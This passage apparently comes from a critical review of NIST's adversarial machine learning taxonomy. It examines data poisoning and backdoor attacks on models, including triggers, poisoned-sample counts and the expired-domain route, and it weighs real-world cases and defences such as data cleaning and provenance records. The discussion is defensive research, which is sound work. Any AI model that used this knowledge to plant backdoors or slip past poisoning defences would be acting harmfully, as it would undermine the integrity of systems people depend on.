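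The division between availability and integrity is useful in a similar way, because accuracy checks suit only availability poisoning. A developer who classifies both kinds of attack as "data poisoning" might assume that one check covers both. The industrial detector is an exception, but the rule holds for most of the attacks in this literature.

NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list the taxonomy among the institute's cybersecurity projects on AI, alongside its AI Risk Management Framework. According to the National Law Review, the Cyber AI Profile extends checks on suppliers to the origin and integrity of their data. NIST is also developing more detailed guidance, called control overlays, for securing AI systems. The taxonomy could give both projects a common set of names for the attacks they are meant to prevent. Its mention on a slide shows that NIST still considers it relevant,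 but not that organisations use its categories or that those who do are more secure.

### Real-world difficulty and defences

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over the training process. But under their own definitions, an attacker needs to control only some of the training data, and elsewhere in the NIST report they cite work by Carlini and colleagues on expired web domains as evidence that an attacker with little money could do this. The difficulty depends on where the data come from. Most practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues said that outsiders had no access to their training data, which supports NIST's view for many companies, but not for those that train models on pages from the open web.

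The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues describes poisoning attacks on generative models as possibly practical because they require a relatively small portion of the data. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, so difficulty should be measured by that number rather than by a fixed share of the data, which can overstate how much an attacker has to supply when the data set is large. Their result concerns attacks that use triggers and doesn't establish the same for targeted attacks.

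The report's three real-world cases are weaker than Vassilev and colleagues suggest. The report presents Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal as documented poisoning attacks. It says attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's filter at about the time of the Tay incident in 2016, which let them send other malicious mail undetected. Bursztein's account from inside Google describes a different method and later dates, and doesn't report any success. The public accounts of Tay and VirusTotal don't establish whether poisoning changed a model at all. None of the three cases is known to be targeted poisoning, so the section gives no evidence of how often anyone attempts it.

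Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The theoretical result they cite is the impossibility proof by Jagielski and colleagues, which concerns whole subpopulations. The proofs by Gao, Hanneke and their colleagues would have been better support because they deal directly with targeted poisoning, although they also give guarantees when the poisoned share of the data is small.

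For targeted poisoning, the 2025 edition recommends access controls, cleaning and validating the training data, and keeping records that show where the data came from and that nobody has altered it. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues mentioned only record-keeping and differential privacy. The longer list is better, because record-keeping doesn't catch poisons that were in the data from the start. Later tests of data cleaning, such as those of SAGE, have been encouraging, but the attackers in those tests weren't trying to evade the defence.

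The list omits certificates from voting, even though they guarantee individual predictions. Vassilev and colleagues name Deep Partition Aggregation, which provides such certificates, only in the section on backdoors, so a developer who reads only about targeted poisoning would miss it.

The report suggests pruning, retraining or fine-tuning a model once someone detects a backdoor in it. The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues weaken the case for fine-tuning, since their backdoor often survived it. Their trigger also varies from image to image, and Vassilev and colleagues had already warned that many backdoor defences assume a fixed one. They also write that most defences against attacks on machine learning rest on experiments, without the kind of proof that supports modern cryptography, and may fail against new attacks.
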